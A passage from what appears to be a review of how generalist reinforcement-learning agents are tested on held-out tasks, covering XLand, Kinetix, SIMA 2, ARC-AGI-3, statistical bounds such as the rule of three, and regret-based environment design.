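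Such a condition tests something different from a zero-shot score. When the rules are visible, a single trial shows whether the agent can use a description of how its world works, which is close to Richens and Everitt's theorem, where the agent is assumed to have information about each shift. If the rules are hidden, the agent can also do well on a single trial through lucky guesses or familiar patterns, and only further trials show whether it can find out what has changed. The agent then stores what it learns about the new rules in its memory rather than its weights. Anyone trying to extract a world model from the policy would therefore have to specify the trial, since before the first one there is nothing about these rules to extract.

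Deciding how much time to allow is harder. Wang and colleagues recommend judging agents by their performance at the end of a long history, because good general learners can perform poorly at first. But with enough time, much cruder methods also pass. On AnyMDP tasks with 16 states, their agent reached 95.3% of the best possible performance after 29 attempts. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch, reached 92.0% after about 4,700. Q-learning records how good each action is in each state but not where the action leads, so it can succeed at a fixed goal without a world model. The test would therefore separate the two methods if it allowed 100 attempts, but not if it allowed 10,000.

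AdA's score also ignores failures during practice, because it counts only the last trial. An agent that destroys its ingredients in twelve trials and succeeds in the thirteenth gets a full score, whereas Lin and colleagues' regret includes all twelve failures. Both measures rely on a reset that undoes the damage, but in an environment where a mistake is permanent, the agent has only its first trial.

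## Other task generators: grid worlds, physics puzzles and worlds made by models

Most of the held-out tasks in Procgen and in DeepMind's two XLand projects came from the same generator as the training tasks. Later projects test agents on tasks that differ more from their training. Some withhold a whole type of goal or a whole game, and others use hand-designed tests. Many of the newer agents also start from a pretrained language model, which makes it harder to tell whether a test task is new to them.

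### Withholding a type of goal

An unseen game in XLand is a new combination of predicates that the agent already knows. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *XLand-MiniGrid* by withholding certain types of goal from training entirely. DeepMind hadn't released XLand, so the team first rebuilt AdA's version as a two-dimensional grid world that anyone can download.

As in AdA's tasks, production rules create the objects that the goal requires, and other rules lead to dead ends, but here the chain of rules can branch. To get a red circle next to a green one, for example, the agent may need a separate series of rules to make each circle. A task can have up to 18 rules. Nikulin and colleagues published at least a million sets of rules for each of four levels of variety. At the lowest level, called "trivial", the agent doesn't need any production rules to reach its goal.

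For the test, they trained an agent on tasks with every kind of rule but none of the withheld goal types, then scored it on 4,096 tasks that had those goals. It did much worse on these than on its training tasks at every level of variety, including the trivial one, so long sequences of rules can't be the whole explanation.

In these experiments the agent never sees its goal and has to discover it from the rewards, so the result doesn't show that the agent would fail if told the new goal. Training may have taught it to try only what was rewarded before, in which case it would rarely discover a new goal. The score also sums the returns from 25 trials, so it mixes first attempts with later learning. A proper zero-shot test would show the agent its goal and count only the first trial. Researchers can reveal the goal using the published software.

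Because the software and task lists are public, other researchers can choose their own hold-out rule and check it exactly. Nobody outside DeepMind can do this for XLand, and the published descriptions of its hold-out rule differ slightly. But the public tasks take place in a much simpler world than XLand's, with no slopes to climb or objects to throw.

### Random training tasks and hand-made tests

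Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, went further in drawing training and test tasks from different sources. They trained an agent on randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, then tested it on 74 levels that people had designed.

The goal in every level is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Almost everything else varies. A level consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls all the thrusters and any motors in the joints, so in effect it has a different body each time. The generator starts with an empty scene and adds shapes, either loose or attached to existing ones. It makes sure each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and throws out any level that is solved when the agent does nothing.

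The generator can't easily recognise impossible levels, so the training method filters them out. It regularly tries the agent on random levels and keeps those with the highest values of

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. An impossible level therefore drops out, but so does a possible one that the agent hasn't yet managed to solve.

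The hand-made levels include walking robots, a pinball table, a catapult and a lunar lander. All of them lie within the generator's support, the set of tasks it can produce with nonzero probability, but random shapes will hardly ever form a pinball table. A test on new random levels, like Procgen's, would almost never include such a case, so an agent could fail at all of them without visibly lowering its average. The hand-made levels test how the agent copes with parts of the support where it has had little or no practice.

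After 5 billion steps of training, the agent solved most of the small levels, far more than a policy that acts at random. It solved a smaller share of the medium levels and progressed slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Matthews and colleagues suspect that more of the random levels are impossible at larger sizes, which would leave the agent with less useful practice.

These failures are easier to interpret than failures in XLand. The agent receives the position, speed and physical properties of every object, and the physics is deterministic, so a single policy without memory could in theory play every level perfectly. The solve rate is also an absolute measure, whereas XLand's normalised scores depend on how good the other agents are. However, Kinetix tests much less than XLand when it comes to goals, because the agent always has the same one.

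In a separate experiment, Matthews and colleagues tested how well the agent could steer unfamiliar bodies. They put a machine in the middle of the scene and a target out of reach at the top, so the best the agent could do was move the machine directly beneath it. Under random control, the machine's position was unrelated to the target's. The trained agent steered a car and a thruster-driven machine accurately, and a snake slightly less so. It had weaker control over 2,000 randomly assembled machines, perhaps because some of them can't move well.

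The most surprising result comes from Car-Ramp, a level where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that trained for a billion steps on this level alone never reached the target. The general agent had never seen the level and succeeded about 5% of the time. It may have learned from other levels that backing up can help, which the agent trained only on Car-Ramp had no easy way to discover. But Matthews and colleagues found only two levels out of 74 where general training followed by some practice on the level succeeded and training on the level alone did not.

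### Withholding whole games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used commercial video games instead of a generator. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini, Google's language and vision model, with further training in ten virtual environments, seven of them commercial games. It takes the screen image and written instructions such as "gather wood" as input, and plays with a simulated keyboard and mouse. The main test used two games withheld from this further training, which had different graphics, menus and rules.

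In Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of only two. Like participation in XLand, this count doesn't show how often the agent succeeded at each type. The other game was ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. In both games, SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's.

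The team also tested people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these people succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer. But people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly, so a longer time limit might well have widened the gap.

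ASKA resembles several of the games the agent trained on. Like them, it involves gathering resources, crafting and fighting, and one of them, Valheim, is also about Viking survival. The team therefore tried The Gunk, a less similar, story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out from the on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the device. However, a person gave it instructions throughout, and the team reported no success rate for this demonstration.

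Testing on a withheld game changes far more at once than testing on a withheld combination of predicates, and the people who trained the agent didn't write the test games. But two games are a very small sample, however many tasks each contains. XLand has many more test games, but they all share the same objects and physics.

### Worlds without a written generator

SIMA 2 also acted in worlds produced by Genie 3, a neural network that turns a text description or a starting image into a scene that responds to the keyboard and mouse. Researchers call such a network a world model. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is used loosely for both learned simulators and an agent's own predictions. The theorems about robust competence concern a world model inside the agent, whereas Genie 3 is outside it and takes the place of the task generator.

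SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but in selected examples it walked to named landmarks in photorealistic streets and landscapes. In a later, scored experiment, the SIMA Team trained the agent in urban worlds generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural ones, where one task was to find a red mushroom. The newly trained agent did better than the original SIMA 2 on most of the natural tasks, so practice in one kind of scenery helped in another, although the tasks in both mainly involved navigation. A Gemini model awarded the scores. The team had adjusted the model's instructions so that its scores would agree with human judgements on a small set of recordings, but the model and the agent belong to the same family and may share some mistakes.

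It is hard to say what a test in such worlds covers. Anyone can read the rules of Kinetix and work out whether the generator could produce a given level, but Genie 3 has no such rules, only the weights of a network. The formal definition of support is of little use here, because if the network picks each image with some randomness, almost any sequence of images, including nonsense, may have a probability slightly above zero. We would need to know which kinds of world come up reasonably often. Researchers can generate a few thousand worlds and look at them, but they can't list the kinds that are missing.

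This also affects the hold-out rule. The SIMA Team could divide worlds only by description, into urban and natural. A street and a forest may have exactly the same physics, so the test could involve only new scenery. In XLand 2.0, by contrast, researchers can compare two tasks rule by rule.

An agent's failure in a learned simulator is also ambiguous, because the simulator may be at fault. The theorem about agents that achieve every goal assumes that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A hand-written simulator can guarantee this, but a learned one may let a door vanish while the agent is looking the other way, so the agent cannot go through it. Despite these drawbacks, Genie 3 can produce an enormous range of scenes without anyone programming them.

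### Puzzles for language models

Language models now train on generated tasks as well. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers over 100 generators of puzzles in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with a program that checks the answers. Researchers can set the difficulty, so they can train a model on small puzzles and test it on large ones. The leading models of early 2025 struggled at the harder settings. *TRON* (2026) takes the same approach to image puzzles, with 520 generators.

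A new seed gives a puzzle that no model has seen, as in Procgen. But the puzzle is still of a known type, and a model could learn a separate trick for each of the 100 types. Testing broader generalization requires withholding entire generators, and someone has to decide whether those are different enough from the ones used in training.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) proposes a practical rule for deciding when two games are too similar. They are if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. By this rule, two XLand goals that differ only in the colour of an object would count as the same game. The benchmark has no generator; a small studio wrote its 135 interactive games by hand, of which 25 are public and 110 are private.

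The games take place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and come without instructions or a stated goal. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two of them could finish. If a model takes more actions than a good human player to complete a level, it scores (h/a)² for that level, where h is the human's number of actions and a is the model's. A model that takes twice as many actions therefore scores 25%. The count includes actions spent exploring, whereas AdA's last-trial score excludes them.

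The leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The table shows how fast the scores rose, and how much they depend on the software around the model:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
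| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to everyone and weren't made for the test. The policy being tested is the model together with its memory software, so the same weights can produce a mediocre policy or an almost perfect one depending on that software.

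A team at Duke University built a program to help models play three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the score stayed at 0%. Part of the competence in the successful case came from the people who wrote the program.

### When a held-out task may not be new

The Kinetix agent started with random weights and learned only from the generator's levels, so researchers know exactly what it has practised. A pretrained model has already learned from a huge collection of text and images before anyone divides the tasks into training and test sets. Its developers can withhold a game from later training, but they have no good way to remove anything the model already knows about it.

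The SIMA Team withheld the experience of playing Minecraft, but not knowledge about it. They chose the game partly because there is so much material about it, to see whether Gemini's knowledge would help. They chose ASKA because it is recent, but it had been available since June 2024, well over a year before they published their results, so Gemini's training data may have included material about it too. Knowledge alone isn't enough to do well in these games, though. In SIMA 2's training environments, two Gemini models without the gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks.

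Prior knowledge can even hurt performance. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a key-combining game for Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

A model may also have trained on many imitations of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, train the model on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles remain secret, but the model has practised on so many similar ones that it hardly needs to adapt. A public generator makes this easier because the puzzles and the checker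 already exist.

The Foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3. The earlier benchmarks represent colours by numbers. The test prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The model had evidently learned the format, although this doesn't show that it had seen any of the private puzzles.

Claude Opus 5 is harder to judge. ARC Prize attributed its jump to 30.2% to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, give this suspicion some support, because Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there. In one game with common mechanics, it stated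 the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the game instead of exploring it. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Both explanations may be partly right, but two games are too few to show how much each contributed.

The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, since OpenAI also had time to prepare for the format. The score shows that the model can play these games efficiently at first sight, but not how different they were from anything it had practised. This uncertainty remains even when the games are kept more secret, as in the annual ARC Prize competition, because competitors know the format and are free to train on as many imitations as they can make. The competition uses 55 games that only a few partners have seen, and the winning programs can run offline, so they needn't send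 the games to an outside company. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

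## What a finite sample of tasks shows about the whole class

Even if every held-out task is new to the agent, a test covers only a few members of the class, and any claim about the others is an inference. The strength of that inference depends largely on whether the claim is about the average task or every task. A score from a random sample is good evidence about average performance and weaker evidence about rare failures, and it can't prove that the agent succeeds on every task.

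### One failure against any number of successes

A single failure on a solvable task refutes the claim that an agent succeeds on every solvable task. For example, the XLand agent failed zero-shot to lead a co-player to a coloured floor, and fine-tuning later showed that the task is solvable.

If an agent acts partly at random, one failed attempt shows only that its success rate on that task is below 100%. Researchers have to repeat the attempt to estimate how far below. If the agent failed thirty times in a row in a maze that a perfect player always solves, its success rate there would be very unlikely to exceed 10%.

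Successes prove the claim only if they cover every task in the class. This is feasible for the five-by-five mazes without loops. Stooke and colleagues report that XLand agents trained at about 50,000 steps a second, and at that speed a deterministic agent could play all 13 billion mazes in about five months. Attempting each of XLand's 10¹⁸ goals once, at 900 steps per attempt, would take about 570 million years, even with only one world and one co-player per goal.

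### The rule of three

For larger classes, researchers have to rely on samples. If an agent fails on a fraction p of the tasks, the probability that it succeeds on n independent random tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If it were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20.

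On XLand's test set, the final agent earned some reward on every task that a human could complete. If we count any reward as a success and set aside the impossible tasks for now, the agent succeeded on 1,678 game-world pairs without a failure. Its failure rate is then at most 3/1,678, or about 0.18%.

The size of the class doesn't appear in this calculation. Passing all 1,678 sampled tasks gives the same bound for a class of a million tasks as for one of 10¹⁸, which is why such a small test can be informative about XLand. But the number of failures the bound allows grows with the class. If 10¹⁸ goals all count equally, 0.18% of them is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ goals. To lower the bound to a single goal, researchers would need 3 × 10¹⁸ random tests without a failure, three times the number of goals.

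Random sampling can't establish that a condition holds for all goals, or even for "almost all" in the mathematical sense, because it can't rule out a tiny nonzero failure rate. An agent could lose every bet used to extract a world model without noticeably changing its failure rate.

Sampling works much better for conditions on average performance. The maze agent from the beginning escaped from 870 of 1,000 held-out mazes, which puts its average success rate over the whole class between about 85% and 89%. Testing it on four times as many mazes would halve that range.

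### How many independent tests XLand contains

Each pair of world and game appears in seven test tasks, each with a different co-player. Counting all 11,746 tasks would lower the bound to 0.026%, but it would overstate the evidence, because an agent that can't find the ramp in some world will probably fail there whoever else is playing. If it can find the ramp, the other six results add little.

A standard correction for grouped samples shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group. The effective number of tests is then

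11,746 / (1 + 6ρ)

The number of effective tests falls from 11,746 if ρ = 0, when the tasks are independent, to 1,678, the number of pairs, if ρ = 1. If ρ were 0.5, there would be about 2,900, giving a bound of 0.10%. Stooke and colleagues don't report ρ, so the safer bound is 0.18%, which assumes ρ = 1.

Even the 1,678 pairs aren't fully independent. Most of the test worlds were made by repeatedly altering one open room, so they may share features. An agent that has trouble with one of these features could fail in many related worlds, and a sample with few of those worlds could miss the problem.

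The bound also applies only to the seven co-players in the test. For estimating how often a new co-player would make the agent fail, the sample size is seven. Even if DeepMind had picked those seven at random from all possible co-players, seeing no failures against them would be compatible with failure against up to 35% of the rest. They were not a random sample, and they include one co-player that stands still and another that moves at random.

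### The choice of tasks and the excluded failures

The 3/n bound applies to the distribution that the test tasks came from, which here is the mixture that Stooke and colleagues designed. That mixture includes extra worlds with central islands and narrow doorways because these rarely appeared otherwise. For a single type of game, n is the number of tests of that type. If a tenth of the pairs were fully competitive, the bound for fully competitive games would be about 1.8%.

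The calculation also assumes that nobody removed tasks after seeing the results. The XLand agent's participation was 95% before any exclusions. Stooke and colleagues then examined the failed tasks and found that nearly all of them required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one task, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. They judged these tasks impossible and removed them, which raised participation to 100%.

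Excluding impossible tasks is reasonable, since no agent can succeed on them. But the researchers already knew that the agent had failed every task they were judging, so wrongly excluding a task could only improve its record. Whether an agent can get a co-player onto a certain floor also depends on the co-player, as the probe task with the follower showed. If even one excluded pair was solvable, the bound rises by more than half.

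The table shows how the bound changes with these choices. For simplicity, it keeps the number of pairs at 1,678 throughout.

| What counts as the sample | Highest failure rate compatible with the results |
|---|---|
| 11,746 tasks, as if all were independent | 0.026% |
| 1,678 pairs, no failures | 0.18% |
| 1,678 pairs, one failure | 0.28% |
| 1,678 pairs, 5% failures | About 6% |
| Seven co-players, as if chosen at random | 35% |

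All of these figures count participation as success, which is a very low standard. Under a stricter one, the agent would not have succeeded on every goal. Its 10th percentile normalised score was 82%, so it scored 82% or less on about a tenth of the goals.

### Can similar tasks fill the gaps?

The rule of three treats each task as a separate case. If the agent's scores were close on similar tasks, success on one task would also be evidence about those near it, and a well-spaced set of tests could cover the whole class.

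To see how many tests this would take, suppose that each task is described by d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the heights of floor tiles or the positions of objects. Let the distance between two tasks be the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. Suppose also that the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1, is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its scores on two tasks differ by at most L times the distance between them.

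Suppose the agent scores at least 0.9 on every tested task, and we want to guarantee at least 0.8 on all the others. Every task must then lie within 0.1/L of a tested one. A regular grid with that property needs

N = (L / 0.2)^d

tests. With L = 1, this is five tests for each dimension, multiplied together:

| Numbers needed to describe a task | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
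| 10 | About 9.8 million |
| 25 | About 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 81 | About 4 × 10⁵⁶ |

A grid of tests would justify a claim about all tasks, which random sampling can't do, but it is practical only when very few things vary. At five tests per dimension, a test set the size of XLand's would be large enough for four dimensions but not for five, and the tile heights of a 9 by 9 XLand world alone account for 81. If the score could change twice as fast between tasks, the grid would need ten tests per dimension.

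Scores can also change abruptly between similar tasks. The wall-follower can solve a loop-free maze that has its exit in the middle and a corridor around the outside blocked by a single wall. It reaches the blockage, turns back along the inner side and eventually finds the exit. Without that wall, it circles the outer corridor until time runs out, and its score drops from 1 to 0.

### What XLand's smoothness results cover

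Stooke and colleagues call XLand's task space smooth and prove this for games, but their proofs concern properties of the games themselves. One such property is exploration difficulty, the share of true/false combinations of predicates in which no player earns a reward. Two games' exploration difficulties differ by at most the distance between the games. Another property, competitiveness, can change faster. For instance, if one player's goal changes in a game where three quarters of the combinations reward nobody, competitiveness can change by up to four times the distance.

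For worlds, they offer an experiment instead of a proof. They altered a set of 9 by 9 worlds up to 30 times and compared path lengths between tiles before and after. Small changes to the landscape generally led to small changes in the overall pattern of path lengths. But this pattern can stay almost the same even when a change cuts off the one path the agent needs.

These results don't involve an agent, so we can't use them to infer an agent's score on one task from its score on a similar one. The distance between goals would be little help with this, because it depends only on which combinations of predicates earn a reward. A goal that requires three predicates at once is true in only one of eight combinations, if every combination is possible, so any two such goals are at most ¼ apart. One might require the agent to hold a sphere, and the other might require its opponent to hold one. Stooke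 and colleagues consider the second impossible to bring about. If the agent's score were 1-Lipschitz in this distance, a perfect score on any one of these goals would guarantee at least 0.75 on all the rest.

### When similar environments have similar solutions

There is a classical result about the score of an agent. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, call it the Simulation Lemma. It compares two environments with the same states and actions, in which an attempt lasts H steps and the total reward is at most 1. If the rewards for any action differ by at most ξ_r, and the probabilities of its outcomes by at most ξ_tr, then for any fixed policy

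difference in expected return ≤ H × (ξ_r + ξ_tr)

A grid of tests would need this kind of smoothness, but the lemma guarantees it only for tiny differences. To guarantee that a 50-step maze agent loses no more than 0.1 in return, the outcome probabilities in the two mazes must differ by no more than 0.002 for every move in every cell. Removing a wall changes the outcome of one move completely, so ξ_tr is 1 and the lemma limits the difference in return to 50, which rules nothing out. The lemma also assumes that the policy chooses in the same way in both environments, but an agent that reads a new goal or sees a different picture may choose differently.

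Malik and colleagues then ask whether an agent can still learn a policy that works across the whole family when the environments differ somewhat more. The environments have identical, deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ by roughly 1/H per step. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Even so, in the worst case, the number of queries a learner needs to find a policy within ¼ of the best average return grows exponentially, either with H or with the number of features that describe each state and action.

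The proof uses a branching tree of choices. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about 10¹⁵ paths. Small differences in reward are enough to hide the path that works in every environment, so the learner may have to try nearly every path. Solving one environment doesn't help much, because other paths that are good there may be bad elsewhere.

Learning becomes manageable under a stronger condition, in which a single policy is close to optimal from every state in every environment, including states that a good player would never reach. When the transitions are also deterministic and the same in every environment, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the policy one step at a time by averaging over sampled environments. By their formula, a 50-step problem with four actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence requires about 2.2 million sampled environments at each step.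 The required number grows polynomially, so the algorithm counts as efficient in theory, but its guarantee covers only average performance across environments.

These theorems are about finding a policy rather than testing one, and their worst cases may be rare in practice. But they show that a policy can work on one task and fail on another with similar rules and rewards. Extending a test result to nearby tasks therefore requires evidence that the same strategy works there too.

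### Searching for hard tasks

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If an agent fails on one task in a million, researchers need a million random tests on average to find one failure. They can instead search for tasks on which the agent does badly. So far they have mostly used such searches to produce training tasks, an approach called unsupervised environment design.

A search for the lowest return would soon end at impossible tasks, such as mazes with a walled-off exit. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore search for the highest regret. On an impossible level, no policy can do better than the agent, so its regret is zero. The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. With π for the policy and θ for the level, it is the policy that achieves

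min over π of (max over θ of Regret(π, θ))

Suppose agent A always escapes from open mazes and escapes from winding ones 60% of the time, while agent B escapes from both kinds 80% of the time. If a few mazes have no way out, both agents have a worst-case return of zero. If open mazes are much more common, A has the higher average. But A's largest regret is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so B is better under the minimax regret rule. Like a condition that must hold for all levels, this rule doesn't depend on how often each level appears.

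Nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary that designs levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, that play them. The adversary and the antagonist are both rewarded with the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, and the protagonist is trained to minimize this difference. The adversary gets no reward for impossible levels and the most for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to design harder levels as the protagonist improves.

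In theory, minimax regret can guarantee success on every solvable task, which random tests can't. Dennis and colleagues prove that if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then the minimax regret rule picks a policy that does so too. Therefore, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states, under these reward conditions the trained agent must be able to solve every solvable level once it and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

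The equilibrium is hard to reach. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach it, because PAIRED trains neural networks by small adjustments, while the proof treats the game as a simple table of strategies. They offer an algorithm that provably converges, but to a weaker kind of equilibrium, where small adjustments no longer help but a larger change might still improve the policy. Their proof also requires a fixed, finite list of levels and restrictions on training, some of which they drop in practice because the results are better without them.

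### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Other methods, such as the prioritised level replay used to train AdA, keep an archive of levels with high estimated regret instead of training a designer. In the robust version of prioritised replay, the agent learns only from archived levels, and new random levels are used only to find candidates for the archive. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret, so it can build difficult ones gradually.

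How well these methods work depends on how well they estimate regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that this estimate is biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. The other, MaxMC, compares the highest return the agent has achieved on the level with the return it predicts as it plays.

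MaxMC fails to detect the kind of failure a tester would want to find. If only reaching the exit earns a reward and the agent has never reached it, the agent's highest return is zero. The estimated regret is then zero or less, as on an impossible level, even if another player could reach the exit every time.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what these methods select in practice and found that the estimates followed the agent's success rate more closely than its regret. The table shows the agent's average success rate on the levels in each archive during training, and the levels' average learnability. Learnability, which Kinetix also uses, peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

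| Method and estimate | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Prioritised replay, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The agent could already solve nearly all of the levels that ACCEL had archived as difficult. Rutherford and colleagues' method, in the last row, selects levels by their learnability, as the Kinetix training does. They also tested replacing the regret estimate with the agent's true failure rate on solvable levels, which is close to its true regret. This worked about as well as their own method, so the problem seems to be the estimates rather than the idea of minimising regret.

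### Scoring an agent on its worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also designed a test that falls between a random sample and a targeted search. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels and have the agent play each one ten times. They pick the α% of levels on which it did worst, have it play those again, and report its average success rate in the second round. This is the ordinary average when α = 100, while smaller values show how the agent does in the tail of the distribution.

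Replaying the worst levels in a second round removes the effect of bad luck. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on every level and made ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, it would do unusually badly on some of them by chance. Its first-round success rate on the worst 1% would be about 58%. When it played those 100 levels again, its success rate would return to about 90%.

The test can therefore distinguish between the two Procgen agents that both average 83%. The agent with an 83% chance of success on every level would score about 83% on its worst tenth of levels, while the one that always fails the same 17% of levels would score zero.

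In JaxNav, where a simulated robot uses laser range readings to get around obstacles, all the training methods had similar averages over the 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did best on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a maze world where the agent sees only a small area in front of it, most methods scored about the same on a set of hand-designed levels, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly better on the worst sampled ones. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid from 60 to 30, all the methods did about equally well, so a tail score depends on the generator's settings as much as an average does.

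Monette and colleagues repeated the test in 2025. In Minigrid, they could calculate the true regret, and the version of their algorithm that used it did much better on the worst levels than any other method. In XLand-MiniGrid and the survival game Craftax, they had to rely on estimates or on learnability, and the results on the worst levels roughly matched those on the full test.

A tail score is stricter than an average, but it still comes from a random sample. If one level in 100,000 is of a certain type, there is a 90% chance that the sample of 10,000 levels contains none, so the worst 1% of a sample can be much easier than the worst level in the class. The test also requires a way to recognise solvable levels. This is simple in a maze, where a program can check for a path to the exit, but much harder in XLand, where the outcome may depend on physics and other players.

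Researchers could take the search further by freezing a trained agent and having an adversary look for levels on which it fails. Finding even one solvable level where the agent fails would refute the claim of universal success, however rare such levels are. A search that found no failures would be harder to interpret, because the 3/n rule doesn't apply when levels aren't picked at random, and a better adversary might find failures that this one missed.

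## What the task generator leaves out

Random sampling and adversarial search can find failures only among tasks that the generator can produce. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* acknowledges that AdA's 1,000 test tasks provide information only about the distribution they came from. A claim about a wider class of tasks also depends on coverage, or how much of that class the test tasks represent. Coverage can fall short when the generator's rules exclude a situation, when the situation is very rare, when two features always appear together, or when researchers remove tasks they believe are unsolvable.

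### Chasms and missing ramps

In each XLand world, the largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playing area. Some worlds have paths so narrow that the agent can easily fall off. But Stooke and colleagues report that no training world had a region the agent couldn't get out of, so a fall at most delayed it.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote tasks in which a chasm separates the agent from an object it has to be near, so it has to build a ramp out of other objects. Instead, it falls into the chasm and stays there for the rest of the attempt. They suggest that the agent assumes it can't get trapped. But it may not represent anything so specific, since an agent that had never had a reason to avoid drops would behave the same way. The width of the gap also seems to matter, because the agent earned some reward in one version of the task but none in another with a wider gap.

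The worlds in the main test set come from the same generator, so they don't contain such chasms either. An agent that walks into every chasm it meets could get a perfect score on the test, no matter how many tasks it included. The rule of three gives no bound on how often the agent fails at chasms, because the sample contains none.

The pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp was another situation that couldn't occur in training, but here the agent succeeded by using a slab as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues report that it first moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a way up, and threw objects around for only about five seconds before the slab landed in a usable position. The agent's estimate of its future reward then rose sharply. Stooke and colleagues can't tell whether it was searching for a hidden ramp or whether it generally moves things around when it doesn't know what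 to do.

Both situations were new and called for an improvised ramp, but mistakes were much harder to recover from at the chasm. Below the raised floor, the agent could keep throwing objects for two minutes, and only one had to land well. It then had to walk up something that looked like a ramp, which it had often done before. At the chasm, one wrong step ended the attempt before throwing objects could help.

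The agent also failed at hand-written tasks that required building several ramps to climb several floors. This isn't surprising if its single ramp was largely luck. Suppose throwing objects around produces a usable ramp in 20% of attempts. If the chance of building each ramp is independent, two ramps would appear in 4% of attempts and three in less than 1%. The real odds would probably be worse, because the agent has to build all the ramps within the same two minutes and needs suitable objects on the middle floors.

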